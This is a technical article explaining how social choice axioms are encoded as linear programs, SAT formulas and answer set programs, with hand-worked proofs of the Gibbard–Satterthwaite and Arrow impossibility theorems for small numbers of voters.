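# Searching for voting rules by computer: social choice axioms as linear constraints and answer set programs

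## Voting rules, axioms and the size of the search

Social choice theory studies methods for turning the preferences of several people into one collective decision. Theorists commonly write down axioms, which are properties that a voting rule ought to have, and ask which rules satisfy them all. Often no rule does, and proofs of such impossibility theorems can be hard to find. In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin began to use computers for part of this work. Endriss (2023) explains the approach step by step in *Automated Reasoning for Social Choice Theory*. For a fixed number of voters and options, a voting rule is a finite table with one row for each way the voters might vote. Each axiom restricts the entries in the table. Researchers can then use a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for solutions to a set of constraints, to check whether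 any rule satisfies a given list of axioms.

### Profiles and rules

Suppose that n voters each rank m alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A profile is a list of these rankings, one for each voter. With three voters and three alternatives, one profile is ABC, BCA, CAB, where ABC means that voter 1 ranks A first, B second and C third. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

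A choice rule returns exactly one winning alternative for every profile. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, for example, the alternative with the most first places wins, and if several tie, the one with the earliest letter wins. In Condorcet's profile each alternative has one first place, so A wins. A ranking rule returns a ranking of all the alternatives for every profile, for instance by sorting them by their number of first places and breaking ties alphabetically. A lottery rule returns a probability distribution over the alternatives for every profile. One such rule draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, so A, B and C each win Condorcet's profile with probability one third. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, called lottery rules decision schemes. Other work calls the three kinds resolute social choice functions, social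 welfare functions and social decision schemes, respectively.

### The axioms

Two axioms concern symmetry. *Anonymity* requires that the outcome stay the same when voters swap ballots. Plurality satisfies it because it only counts ballots, while a rule that always elects voter 1's favourite does not. *Neutrality* requires that renaming the alternatives rename the outcome in the same way. Alphabetical tie-breaking violates neutrality. If A and B are swapped on every ballot in Condorcet's profile, neutrality requires that B win, but the result is another three-way tie and A wins again.

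Other axioms require the outcome to reflect what voters agree on. Under *Pareto efficiency*, a choice rule never elects an alternative if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. With the ballots ABC, ACB and CAB, everyone prefers A to B, so B must not win. *Unanimity* is weaker for choice rules, requiring only that an alternative win when every voter ranks it first, as A must with the ballots ABC, ABC and ACB. For ranking rules, unanimity means that the output places one alternative above another whenever all voters do, so ABC, ACB and CAB must produce a ranking with A above B. *Ontoness* is weaker still and requires only that each alternative win in at least one profile, so a rule that never elects C is not onto.

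*Non-dictatorship* requires that no voter's ballot always determines the outcome. A choice rule that copies voter 2's first place violates it, and so does a ranking rule that copies voter 2's whole ranking. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* applies to ranking rules and relates the outputs for different profiles. If every voter orders A and C the same way in two profiles, the two outputs must also order A and C the same way. In both Condorcet's profile and the profile BAC, CAB, BCA, voter 1 puts A above C and the other two put C above A, so the collective order of A and C must be the same in both, regardless of where the voters place B.

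*Strategy-proofness* requires that no voter can get a preferred outcome by reporting a false ranking. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking violates it in Condorcet's profile, where A wins. If voter 2, whose true ranking is BCA, reports CBA instead, C gets a second first place and wins, and voter 2 prefers C to A. Endriss illustrates this with a stylised Florida in 2000, where Nader supporters who preferred Gore to Bush had reason to vote for Gore.

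For ranking rules, the definition of strategyproofness must also specify how voters compare output rankings, since a voter's ranking of the alternatives does not determine this. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that voters want an output close to their own ranking, measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives on which two rankings disagree. A voter with the ranking ABC then prefers the output BAC, at distance 1, to CAB, at distance 2. Other distances give other versions of the axiom and possibly other theorems. Lottery rules raise the same problem, because voters have to compare probability distributions.

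### Two classical theorems

The best-known result about strategy-proofness is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that with three or more alternatives no choice rule is all of strategy-proof, onto and non-dictatorial. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, proved it independently. Each condition is needed. A rule that always elects A is strategy-proof, since no lie changes the outcome, but it is not onto. A rule that always elects voter 1's favourite is strategy-proof and onto, but dictatorial. With only two alternatives, A and B, electing A unless a majority prefers B meets all three conditions.

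Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is that no ranking rule for three or more alternatives satisfies unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. Ranking the alternatives by majority comparison would satisfy all three if it always produced a ranking, but in Condorcet's profile it produces a cycle. Arrow allowed ties in both the voters' rankings and the collective ranking. The theorem also holds without ties, and excluding them leaves far fewer profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 13 rankings of three alternatives with ties, hence 13^3 = 2,197 profiles for three voters. Without ties there are 6 rankings and 216 profiles.

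Both theorems assume that voters may have any ranking. The set of allowed rankings is called the domain, and good rules can exist on a smaller domain. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, and each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie to either side of it. With an odd number of voters, electing the median favourite is then strategy-proof, onto and non-dictatorial. A search therefore also requires choosing a domain beforehand.

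### Why listing the rules fails

Once n, m and the domain are fixed, there are finitely many rules, so one could in principle test each against the axioms. In practice there are usually too many. There are m! possible rankings, so n voters can produce (m!)^n profiles. A choice rule picks one of m possible winners for each profile, and each pick is independent, so there are m^((m!)^n) choice rules. For ranking rules, the base is m! instead of m.

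| Voters | Alternatives | Profiles | Choice rules | Ranking rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 3^36 ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 | 6^36 ≈ 10^28 |
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 3^216 ≈ 10^103 | 6^216 ≈ 10^168 |
| 2 | 4 | 576 | 4^576 ≈ 10^347 | 24^576 ≈ 10^795 |
| 2 | 5 | 14,400 | 5^14,400 ≈ 10^10,065 | 120^14,400 ≈ 10^29,940 |

Even the top row has too many rules to test one by one, and it is the smallest case to which the two theorems apply. A computer that tested a billion rules per second would need nearly five years for the choice rules and more than 300 billion years for the ranking rules. Under anonymity, it does not matter who cast which ballot, so the 36 profiles reduce to 21 and the choice rules to 3^21, about ten billion, which is manageable. Anonymity makes almost no difference to the bottom row.

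A solver gets around this because it does not need complete tables. If two entries of a half-empty table already violate strategy-proofness, so does every way of filling in the rest, and the solver can discard all of those tables together. With two voters and three alternatives, one such conflict eliminates 3^34 choice rules, a ninth of the total. The solver's storage grows with the number of profiles instead of the number of rules, but there can be too many profiles as well. Four alternatives and 12 voters give more than 10^16 profiles, and Geist and Peters point out in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory* that even writing down the constraints for so many is impractical.

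### What the solvers take in and give back

A linear program has real-valued variables, linear equations and inequalities that constrain them, and usually a linear expression to maximise or minimise. Linear means that the constraints may multiply variables by constants and add them up, but not multiply one variable by another. For example, a program might maximise x + y + z, where each variable is between 0 and 1 and x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. The solver returns the maximum, 1.5, and values that reach it, one half for each variable. No total can be higher, because adding the three inequalities gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

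A 0–1 linear program has the same kinds of constraint, but each variable must be 0 or 1. In the example, the best total drops to 1, since setting any two variables to 1 would break an inequality. Such variables suit yes-or-no questions, like whether a rule elects A at a certain profile. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 again gives the linear relaxation. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the 0–1 program, but a 0–1 program can be infeasible even when its relaxation is feasible. If we add the constraint that x + y + z be at least 1.5 to the example, setting every variable to one half still satisfies all the constraints, but no choice of zeros and ones does. Some programs mix both kinds of variable. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) used one to study committee elections in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*. They solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best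 possible value up to a small numerical tolerance, which was 10^-4 in their runs.

A SAT solver works on a formula of propositional logic, whose variables are true or false. The formula normally has to be a list of clauses that must all hold, each made of alternatives joined by "or", such as "p or not q". The solver returns either an assignment that satisfies the formula or, as *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) defines the term, a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Endriss checks the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for two voters and three alternatives this way. He uses 108 variables, one for each pair of a profile and an alternative, and 1,445 clauses, and the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. When he removes ontoness and non-dictatorship, the solver returns a strategy-proof choice rule, or all of them on request. Of the 1.5 × 10^17 choice rules, exactly 17 are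 strategy-proof. Three always elect the same alternative. Twelve only ever elect one of two alternatives, with four rules for each of the three possible pairs. Voter 1 decides in one, voter 2 decides in another, and in each of the other two, a fixed member of the pair wins unless both voters prefer the other. The last two are the dictatorships, which are the only ones that are onto.

An answer set solver takes a logic program, a collection of rules by which some statements justify others. According to the review article *Answer Set Programming at a Glance*, a rule allows the solver to derive its head, the statement on the left, once everything in its body holds, and "not" in a body means "there is no way to derive this". The two rules "open if not closed" and "closed if not open" have two answer sets, one containing only "open" and one containing only "closed". The test for a candidate set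 first deletes every rule whose body has "not a" for some statement a in the set. It then removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules and derives whatever those rules support. If the result is exactly the candidate set, that set is an answer set, also known as a stable model. A rule with no head is a constraint that removes every answer set satisfying its body. The solver returns one answer set, a requested number of them or all of them, or reports that there is none.

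Lifschitz (2008) notes in *What Is Answer Set Programming?* that answer set solvers use search methods derived from those of SAT solvers. However, the two kinds of solver treat circular rules differently. If the only rules are "educated if well paid" and "well paid if educated", a SAT solver accepts an assignment in which both are true, but an answer set contains neither because nothing outside the circle supports them.

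For lottery rules, the table holds probabilities, and researchers use linear programs or SMT solvers. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) treats SMT solving as linear programming with inequalities combined using "and", "or" and "not".

### What an infeasible result means

Depending on its type, a solver may return "infeasible", "unsatisfiable" or "no answer set". If the constraints express the axioms correctly, any of these results proves that no rule for that number of voters and alternatives meets the axioms on that domain. A feasible result proves that such a rule exists, and the values of the variables give the rule's table. A run that hits its time limit proves neither. Berker and colleagues had answers for every committee size with up to seven candidates, but with eight candidates and four seats the solver was still running after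 72 hours.

One infeasible case can be checked by hand. Suppose a choice rule for three voters and three alternatives is anonymous and neutral, and the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB (Condorcet's profile). Renaming A to B, B to C and C to A turns these into BCA, CAB and ABC, the same three ballots cast by different voters. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change, so no such rule exists. With two voters the axioms are compatible, but when the ballots are ABC and BAC, the rule has to elect C, which both voters rank last.

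Whether a suitable rule exists can therefore change when a single voter joins or leaves, and a search settles the question for only one pair (n, m) at a time. Lederer shows that with four alternatives and four voters, no ranking rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof, although such rules exist with three or five voters. Sometimes there is a threshold instead. Geist and Peters consider choice rules for four alternatives that always elect an alternative that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and under which no voter ever does better by staying at home. They report that such rules exist for up to 11 voters but not for 12 or more. Extending a result from one pair to all larger ones takes a separate argument, usually an induction found by hand.

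## Writing the axioms of a choice rule as linear constraints

### One variable for each possible entry

A linear program works with numbers, so a rule's table of winners has to become a table of numbers. For each profile P and each alternative a, let x[P,a] be a 0–1 variable that equals 1 if a wins at P and 0 if it does not. (Lower-case letters stand for any alternative, and A, B and C for particular ones.) Two voters and three alternatives give 36 profiles and therefore 108 variables. Exactly one alternative wins at each profile, so for every P

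x[P,A] + x[P,B] + x[P,C] = 1.

The choice rules correspond exactly to the zero-one solutions of these 36 equations. For example, if P is the profile ABC, BAC, then plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking sets x[P,A] = 1 and x[P,B] = x[P,C] = 0.

Endriss's SAT formula uses the same 108 variables, with true and false in place of 1 and 0. Each clause of such a formula translates into one linear inequality, in which "not q" becomes 1 − q and the terms must sum to at least 1. For example, "p or not q" becomes p + 1 − q ≥ 1, or p ≥ q. In the other direction, a linear constraint may need several clauses. The equation above needs four, one requiring that some alternative win and three requiring, for each pair of alternatives, that they not both win.

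Berker and colleagues moved from SAT to mixed-integer programs because SAT solvers perform poorly with many voters. A linear program can also have an objective. In Conitzer and Sandholm's program from *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, the variables are the probabilities of each outcome for each combination of reported preferences, and the objective might be to maximise the voters' expected total utility. The chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* explains that a mixed-integer version designs rules without randomness.

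That restriction to zeros and ones makes the problem harder to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, even with two voters, it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic strategy-proof rule can reach a given expected total utility. A fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for many others that computer scientists believe to be hard. If the rule may use chance, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

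### Axioms that fix, equate or add up variables

Geist and Peters sort axioms by the number of profiles they refer to, a distinction they take from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Pareto efficiency refers to one profile at a time and fixes variables at zero. If every voter at P prefers some a to b, then x[P,b] = 0. With two voters and three alternatives, this removes 42 of the 108 variables: two at each of the 12 profiles where the voters share a favourite, one at each of 18 other profiles, and none at the remaining six, where the two ballots are exact opposites. Unanimity sets x[P,a] = 1 at the 12 profiles with a shared favourite a and doesn't constrain the other profiles.

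Anonymity requires that x[P,a] = x[P',a] for every a whenever P' contains the same ballots as P in a different order. Six of the 36 profiles have two identical ballots and the other 30 form 15 pairs, so there are 45 such equations. Merging the variables that these equations make equal is simpler, and leaves 21 unordered profiles, written with braces as in {ABC, BAC}, and 63 variables.

Neutrality also consists of equations. If renaming the alternatives turns P into P' and a into a', then x[P,a] = x[P',a']. When P is {ABC, BAC}, anonymity and neutrality together give x[P,A] = x[P,B], so C must be the single winner. If Pareto efficiency also sets x[P,C] = 0, then x[P,A] and x[P,B] must both be one half, but the variables can only be 0 or 1.

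The constraints for ontoness and non-dictatorship each involve every profile. For ontoness, the sum of x[P,a] over all profiles P must be at least 1 for each alternative a. For non-dictatorship, the sum of x[P,a] over all profiles P, where a is a given voter's favourite at P, must be at most 35 for each voter. This second sum counts the profiles at which the voter's favourite wins, which would be all 36 for a dictator.

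| Requirement | Constraint | Number for 2 voters, 3 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | x[P,a] summed over all a equals 1 | 36 |
| Pareto efficiency | x[P,b] = 0 if everyone at P prefers the same a to b | 42 |
| Anonymity | x[P,a] = x[P',a] if P' reorders the ballots of P | 45 |
| Ontoness | x[P,a] summed over all P is at least 1 | 3 |
| Non-dictatorship | x[P, voter's favourite at P] summed over all P is at most 35 | 2 |

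The last two rows contain few constraints, but each has 36 terms, and Geist and Peters warn that the correspondingly long clauses can be hard for solvers. Endriss (2020), in *Computational Social Choice 2020*, uses the fact that a choice rule that is strategy-proof and onto must also be Pareto efficient. Conversely, a Pareto efficient rule is onto, because it elects a whenever everyone ranks a first. A search for strategy-proof choice rules can therefore replace the three long sums with 42 variables fixed at 0 without changing which rules are found. Anonymity similarly makes non-dictatorship redundant, because the winner changes if a dictator swaps ballots with someone who has a different favourite.

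### Strategy-proofness in two forms

Let P and P' differ only in one voter's ballot, and suppose that the ballot in P is that voter's true ranking. If the voter prefers b to a, the rule must not elect a at P and b at P'. The *pairwise form* of strategy-proofness therefore requires

x[P,a] + x[P',b] ≤ 1

for all such P, P', a and b. In the manipulation of plurality from Condorcet's profile, P was ABC, BCA, CAB, and P' had CBA as its second ballot. Voter 2 prefers C to A, so one of the constraints is x[P,A] + x[P',C] ≤ 1. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking elects A at P and C at P', which makes the left side 2.

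With two voters and three alternatives, strategy-proofness takes 1,080 constraints, the product of 2 choices of voter, 36 true profiles, 5 false ballots and 3 pairs of alternatives in which the voter prefers the first to the second. Endriss's formula has 1,296 clauses for strategy-proofness because his program also pairs each profile with itself. The 216 extra clauses forbid two alternatives from winning at the same profile, which other clauses already do.

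The 1,080 constraints also include duplicates. Suppose the voter's ballot ranks b above a in P and a above b in P'. If a wins at P and b wins at P', a voter whose true ballot is the one in P gains by switching to the one in P', and a voter whose true ballot is the one in P' gains by switching the other way. Both cases produce the same inequality. This happens 324 times, so 756 different constraints remain. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which of the two voters deviates, so the number halves to 378.

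The *upper-set form* compares groups of alternatives. For each k, take the voter's k best alternatives according to the true ballot in P. The sum of x[P,a] over this set must be at least the sum of x[P',a] over the same set. For a voter with the ranking ABC, the conditions for k = 1 and k = 2 are

x[P,A] ≥ x[P',A],

x[P,A] + x[P,B] ≥ x[P',A] + x[P',B].

For k = 3 both sides equal 1, so the inequality always holds. For a choice rule, each sum is 1 if the winner is among the voter's k best alternatives and 0 otherwise. The inequality fails exactly when the voter can get one of their k best alternatives by lying but not by telling the truth.

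This form comes from work on lottery rules. In *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, Mennle and Seuken (2015) call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by lying, under any utility function that fits their ranking. Infinitely many functions fit, so the definition gives infinitely many constraints. Mennle and Seuken show that it is enough to check the functions that assign 1 to the k best alternatives and 0 to the rest. Other utility functions between 0 and 1 are weighted averages of these extreme ones. For example, if a voter values A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, the values are 0.6 times (1, 0, 0) plus 0.4 times (1, 1, 0). A lie that does not raise expected utility under either extreme function cannot raise it under their weighted average.

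Conitzer and Sandholm's program has a single inequality for each lie, because the voters' utilities are part of its input. With utilities 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, it reads

2x[P,A] + x[P,B] ≥ 2x[P',A] + x[P',B],

which is the sum of the two upper-set inequalities above. For choice rules this one inequality would do, whatever the utilities, as long as they decrease down the ranking. For lottery rules the numbers matter. A lie could raise the chance of A and lower the chance of B by just enough to leave this voter no better off, yet benefit a voter with the same ranking who cares more about A.

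The upper-set form needs 720 inequalities, while the pairwise form needs 1,080 before removing duplicates. The gap widens with more alternatives, because a ranking of m alternatives has m(m − 1)/2 pairs but only m − 1 upper sets worth checking. With two voters and four alternatives, the upper-set form needs 79,488 inequalities and the pairwise form needs 158,976. Both forms allow the same choice rules, although some fractional values satisfy only the pairwise form.

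The upper-set form also makes it easier to see that a voter who reorders the alternatives below their favourite cannot affect whether the favourite wins. If the voter ranks A first on both ballots, the inequality for k = 1 holds in both directions, so x[P,A] = x[P',A].

### A short contradiction with three voters

A few constraints can make the whole program infeasible. Geist and Peters's teaching example uses the *majority criterion*, which requires an alternative a to win at every profile P where more than half of the voters rank it first. The constraint is x[P,a] = 1 for each such P and a. With three voters and three alternatives, no choice rule satisfies both the majority criterion and strategy-proofness. Geist and Peters's formula for this case has 12,048 clauses, from which they extracted a minimal unsatisfiable set of nine. These nine clauses are contradictory, but removing any one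 makes the rest consistent. Endriss, with a similar formula, first got 21 clauses, then only seven after shuffling the order of the input.

His seven clauses centre on the profile P = BAC, CBA, ACB, where each alternative has one first place:

- If A wins, voter 2, whose ranking is CBA, can report BAC. B then has two first places and wins, and voter 2 prefers B to A.
- If B wins, voter 3, whose ranking is ACB, can report CBA and get C.
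- If C wins, voter 1, whose ranking is BAC, can report ABC and get A.

Let Q be the profile after voter 2's change. Strategy-proofness gives x[P,A] + x[Q,B] ≤ 1, and the majority criterion gives x[Q,B] = 1, so x[P,A] ≤ 0. The other two cases show the same for x[P,B] and x[P,C]. The three variables therefore add up to at most 0, but the equation for P requires them to add up to 1. This argument also holds for fractional values, so the linear relaxation is infeasible too.

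### A longer contradiction with two voters

Brandt, Saile and Stricker note in *Voting with Ties* that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every anonymous and Pareto efficient choice rule can be manipulated when voters have strict rankings. There are exceptions with only two alternatives. For two voters and three alternatives, one can derive the result from the constraints by hand.

Adding up inequalities will not work this time, because the linear relaxation has a solution. It gives each voter's favourite the value one half, or 1 if the favourites coincide, which is the probability that the alternative wins when a voter is drawn at random and that voter's favourite is elected. These values satisfy every constraint except the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1. The proof therefore has to suppose that a particular alternative wins at some profile and follow the consequences.

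Anonymity allows the use of unordered profiles. The table shows what follows in four more profiles if A wins in P0 = {ABC, BAC}. In each row, Pareto efficiency and strategy-proofness eliminate two alternatives, and the equation for that profile then makes A the winner.

| Profile | Pareto efficiency | Strategy-proofness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 = {ABC, BAC} | x[P0,C] = 0 | not used | A (supposed) |
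| P1 = {ABC, BCA} | x[P1,C] = 0 | x[P0,A] + x[P1,B] ≤ 1 | A |
| P2 = {ACB, BCA} | eliminates nothing | x[P2,B] + x[P1,A] ≤ 1 and x[P2,C] + x[P1,A] ≤ 1 | A |
| P3 = {ACB, CBA} | x[P3,B] = 0 | x[P2,A] + x[P3,C] ≤ 1 | A |
| P4 = {ACB, CAB} | x[P4,B] = 0 | x[P3,A] + x[P4,C] ≤ 1 | A |

B cannot win at P1, because the voter who ranks BAC at P0 would then report BCA to get B instead of A. At P2, the voter who ranks ACB could get A by reporting ABC, so A must win or that voter would have a reason to lie. In the upper-set form, this step is the single inequality x[P2,A] ≥ x[P1,A]. C cannot win at P3, because the voter who ranks BCA at P2 would then report CBA to get C instead of A, that voter's last choice. The step to P4 works the same way, with CBA as the true ranking and CAB as the lie.

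Each step swaps two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. If larger changes were allowed, the proof could skip P3, since the voter who ranks BCA at P2 could report CAB directly.

An alternative a *beats* b if a wins when one ballot is abc and the other is bac, where c is the third alternative. A beats B at P0 by assumption, and P4 is the corresponding profile for A and C, so the table proves that if A beats B, then A beats C. Renaming the alternatives doesn't change the constraints, so any alternative that beats one of the others beats both.

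We can apply this to B and C. In their profile, {BCA, CBA}, Pareto efficiency eliminates A, so either B must beat C or C must beat B.

- If B beats C, then B also beats A, so B wins at P0. But A wins there by assumption, and the equation for P0 allows only one winner.
- If C beats B, then C also beats A, so C wins at P4. But A wins there by the last row of the table, and the equation for P4 allows only one winner.

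So A cannot win at P0. Swapping A and B throughout the argument shows that B cannot win there either, and Pareto efficiency rules out C. No alternative is left for {ABC, BAC}, so the program is infeasible. The two halves of the proof together use all 12 unordered profiles in which the voters have different favourites. At the other nine, Pareto efficiency alone determines the winner.

### Without anonymity and on smaller domains

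This contradiction depends on anonymity, though the table does not. If voter 1 casts the first ballot in each row, voter 1's favourite wins in all five. The case in which C beats B still leads to a contradiction, but the other case no longer does. In that case, B wins when voter 1 reports BAC and voter 2 reports ABC, which is compatible with A winning when they swap ballots. Repeating the argument for the remaining pairs shows that voter 1's favourite wins at all 36 profiles. If B wins at the starting profile instead, voter 2 is the dictator.

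This agrees with Endriss's list of the 17 strategy-proof rules, in which only the two dictatorships are onto. Adding the non-dictatorship constraints rules these out too, but makes the contradiction much harder to read. The minimal unsatisfiable set that Endriss extracted for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has 199 clauses, including all three for ontoness, both for non-dictatorship and 158 for strategy-proofness.

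The step from "A beats B" to "A beats C" also works with more voters. Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra, in *Integer Programming and Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, whose main program is for ranking rules, make it a constraint in its own right. For each set S of voters and each ordered pair of alternatives, they define a 0–1 variable g_S(a,b). It equals 1 if b never wins when everyone in S prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. The constraint is

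g_S(a,b) ≤ g_S(a,c),

and it applies whenever the domain contains both abc and bca. To see why, let the voters in S report abc and everyone else bca. If g_S(a,b) = 1, then b does not win. Nor does c, because everyone prefers b to it. So a wins, even though everyone outside S prefers c to a.

Sethuraman and colleagues assume Pareto efficiency and *monotonicity* instead of strategy-proofness. Monotonicity requires a winner to keep winning when ballots change, as long as every alternative a voter ranked below it stays below it. Every strategy-proof choice rule has this property. Monotonicity lets them describe a rule by pairs of alternatives instead of whole profiles, so the program needs fewer variables. For two voters and three alternatives, it has 12 variables instead of 108, not counting those for the sets with no voters or all of them.

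They use these inequalities to prove an impossibility theorem that does not need the full domain. If every ordered pair of alternatives occupies the top two places of some allowed ranking, then every Pareto efficient and monotonic choice rule is dictatorial. This condition requires all six rankings when there are three alternatives, but with four alternatives, 12 of the 24 can be enough, one for each ordered pair.

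The condition fails on the domain where electing the median favourite is strategy-proof. If the alternatives lie on a line in the order A, B, C, the only allowed rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, and none has A and C in the top two places. For two voters, the program shrinks to 16 profiles, 48 variables and 288 pairwise constraints, and becomes feasible even with anonymity and Pareto efficiency. One solution elects whichever of the two favourites is further left. In this solution, A beats B and B beats C, but the argument that B must then beat A fails at its first step, which uses a voter with the excluded ranking CAB.

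Mennle and Seuken cite a 1980 theorem by Hervé Moulin that describes all the solutions on such a domain. Every strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient rule elects the median of the voters' favourites and some fixed, imaginary votes. With two voters there is one imaginary vote, which can be for A, B or C, so the program has three solutions. The leftmost-favourite rule is the one with the imaginary vote for A.

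## The integer program for ranking rules

### One variable for each group of voters

With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 profiles, and a ranking rule has six possible outputs at each. A program with one 0–1 variable for each pair of profile and output would need 216 variables. The main program of Sethuraman and colleagues needs only six because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the collective order of a and b depends only on which voters prefer a to b, so all profiles in which the same voters prefer a to b can share one variable.

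For each set S of voters and each ordered pair of alternatives (a,b), let d_S(a,b) equal 1 if the output ranks a above b whenever everyone in S prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a, and 0 otherwise. These variables give the output at any profile, one pair at a time. Suppose voter 1 reports ABC and voter 2 reports BCA. Only voter 1 prefers A to B and A to C, so d_1(A,B) and d_1(A,C) determine A's position in the output. (The subscript 1 stands for the set containing only voter 1.) Both voters prefer B to C, so the variable for the set of both voters determines the order of B and C.

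Ranking rules that satisfy unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are known as *Arrovian*. Three groups of constraints describe them. For unanimity, if E is the set of all voters, then for every a and b

d_E(a,b) = 1.

The output has no ties, so exactly one of a and b comes out on top. If T is the set of voters outside S, this gives the complement constraint

d_S(a,b) + d_T(b,a) = 1.

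The third group prevents cycles. Take any profile of allowed rankings and any three alternatives. Let H be the set of voters who prefer a to b, I the set who prefer b to c, and J the set who prefer c to a. Then

d_H(a,b) + d_I(b,c) + d_J(c,a) ≤ 2.

A sum of 3 would put a above b, b above c and c above a. Only this third group depends on which combinations of rankings the domain allows, and only through the orders in which any three alternatives can appear.

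With two voters and three alternatives, unanimity leaves 12 variables free, and the complement constraints halve that to six. At most 2^6 = 64 of the roughly 10^28 ranking rules remain. The reduction grows with the number of voters. With ten voters and three alternatives, there are more than 60 million profiles but only 3,066 free variables.

With an odd number of voters, majority rule sets d_S(a,b) = 1 if S contains more than half of them, which satisfies unanimity and the complement constraints on every domain. If it violates a no-cycle constraint, one majority prefers a to b, another b to c and another c to a. Any two majorities share a voter, so at least one voter must have each of the orders abc, bca and cab. Majority rule is therefore Arrovian on any domain that never allows all three orders. If a domain does allow them, dividing the voters among the three orders as evenly as possible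 produces a cycle. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute this result essentially to Amartya Sen.

### Why the solutions are exactly the rules

The 0–1 solutions of these constraints correspond one to one to the Arrovian ranking rules on the domain. As shown above, every Arrovian rule gives a solution, because independence makes its variables well defined and they satisfy all three groups of constraints.

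Conversely, any 0–1 solution defines a ranking rule. At each profile, the rule places a above b if d_S(a,b) = 1, where S is the set of voters who prefer a to b. The complement constraints ensure that exactly one of a and b is above the other. Since the no-cycle constraints also prevent any three alternatives from forming a cycle, the pairwise orders form a single ranking. The rule satisfies unanimity because d_E(a,b) = 1, and independence because the order of a and b depends only on S. Reading the variables off this rule gives back the original solution.

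If every allowed ranking puts a above b, most of the variables for that pair describe cases that occur in no profile. Sethuraman and colleagues fix the values of these variables in advance, because otherwise several solutions would describe the same rule.

### Arrow's theorem as a circle of inequalities

With two voters, the variables for voter 1 determine those for voter 2, so we can write d(a,b) for d_1(a,b). This variable equals 1 if a ends up above b when voter 1 prefers a to b and voter 2 disagrees. Voter 1 is a dictator if all of these variables are 1, and voter 2 is a dictator if all are 0.

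Suppose the domain contains the orders abc and bca, and let voter 1 report the first and voter 2 the second. If d(a,b) = 1, the output ranks a above b. Both voters prefer b to c, so the output also ranks b above c, and hence a above c. But only voter 1 prefers a to c, so d(a,c) must be 1 too. This gives

d(a,b) ≤ d(a,c).

If the two voters swap ballots, the same reasoning gives d(c,a) ≤ d(b,a). On the full domain with three alternatives, six such inequalities are enough to prove Arrow's theorem:

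| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Both prefer | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | BCA | B to C | d(A,B) ≤ d(A,C) |
| BAC | CBA | B to A | d(A,C) ≤ d(B,C) |
| BCA | CAB | C to A | d(B,C) ≤ d(B,A) |
| CBA | ACB | C to B | d(B,A) ≤ d(C,A) |
| CAB | ABC | A to B | d(C,A) ≤ d(C,B) |
| ACB | BAC | A to C | d(C,B) ≤ d(A,B) |

The chain ends where it began, which makes all six variables equal. They are either all 1 or all 0, so the only Arrovian rules are the two dictatorships. The proof uses six of the 36 profiles and no case distinctions. It also holds for fractional values, so the linear relaxation contains only the two dictatorships and their averages.

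Sethuraman and colleagues turn this argument into a test for other domains. They draw a directed graph with one node for each ordered pair of alternatives and an arrow for each inequality of this kind. If the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every node to every other node, then all the variables are equal and only the dictatorships remain.

With more than three alternatives and the full domain, an arrow can replace either member of a pair. A path from (a,b) to (u,v) replaces b with v and then a with u. If v is a, the first step would put a in the pair twice, which is not allowed, so the path instead uses a third alternative c and goes from (a,b) to (c,b) to (c,a) to (u,a). The graph is therefore strongly connected, which proves Arrow's theorem for two voters and three or more alternatives.

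The three rankings in Condorcet's profile, ABC, BCA and CAB, form a domain whose graph is not strongly connected. Its arrows lead only from (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A) to (A,C), (B,A) and (C,B). Setting the first three variables to 0 and the last three to 1 satisfies every inequality and gives a rule without a dictator. On any pair where the two voters disagree, the rule ranks A above C, C above B or B above A. Disagreement on all three pairs would produce a cycle, but any two of these rankings agree on at least one pair, which breaks the cycle. For example, the ballots ABC and BCA produce BAC.

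A graph that is not strongly connected does not always mean that such a rule exists, because some constraints do not fit into the graph. If the domain contains abc and cba, transitivity requires

d(a,b) + d(b,c) ≤ 1 + d(a,c),

d(c,a) ≤ d(c,b) + d(b,a).

When the domain also contains bca or cab, the arrows already imply both inequalities. Otherwise the inequalities are additional restrictions, each with three variables instead of two.

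### From many voters to two

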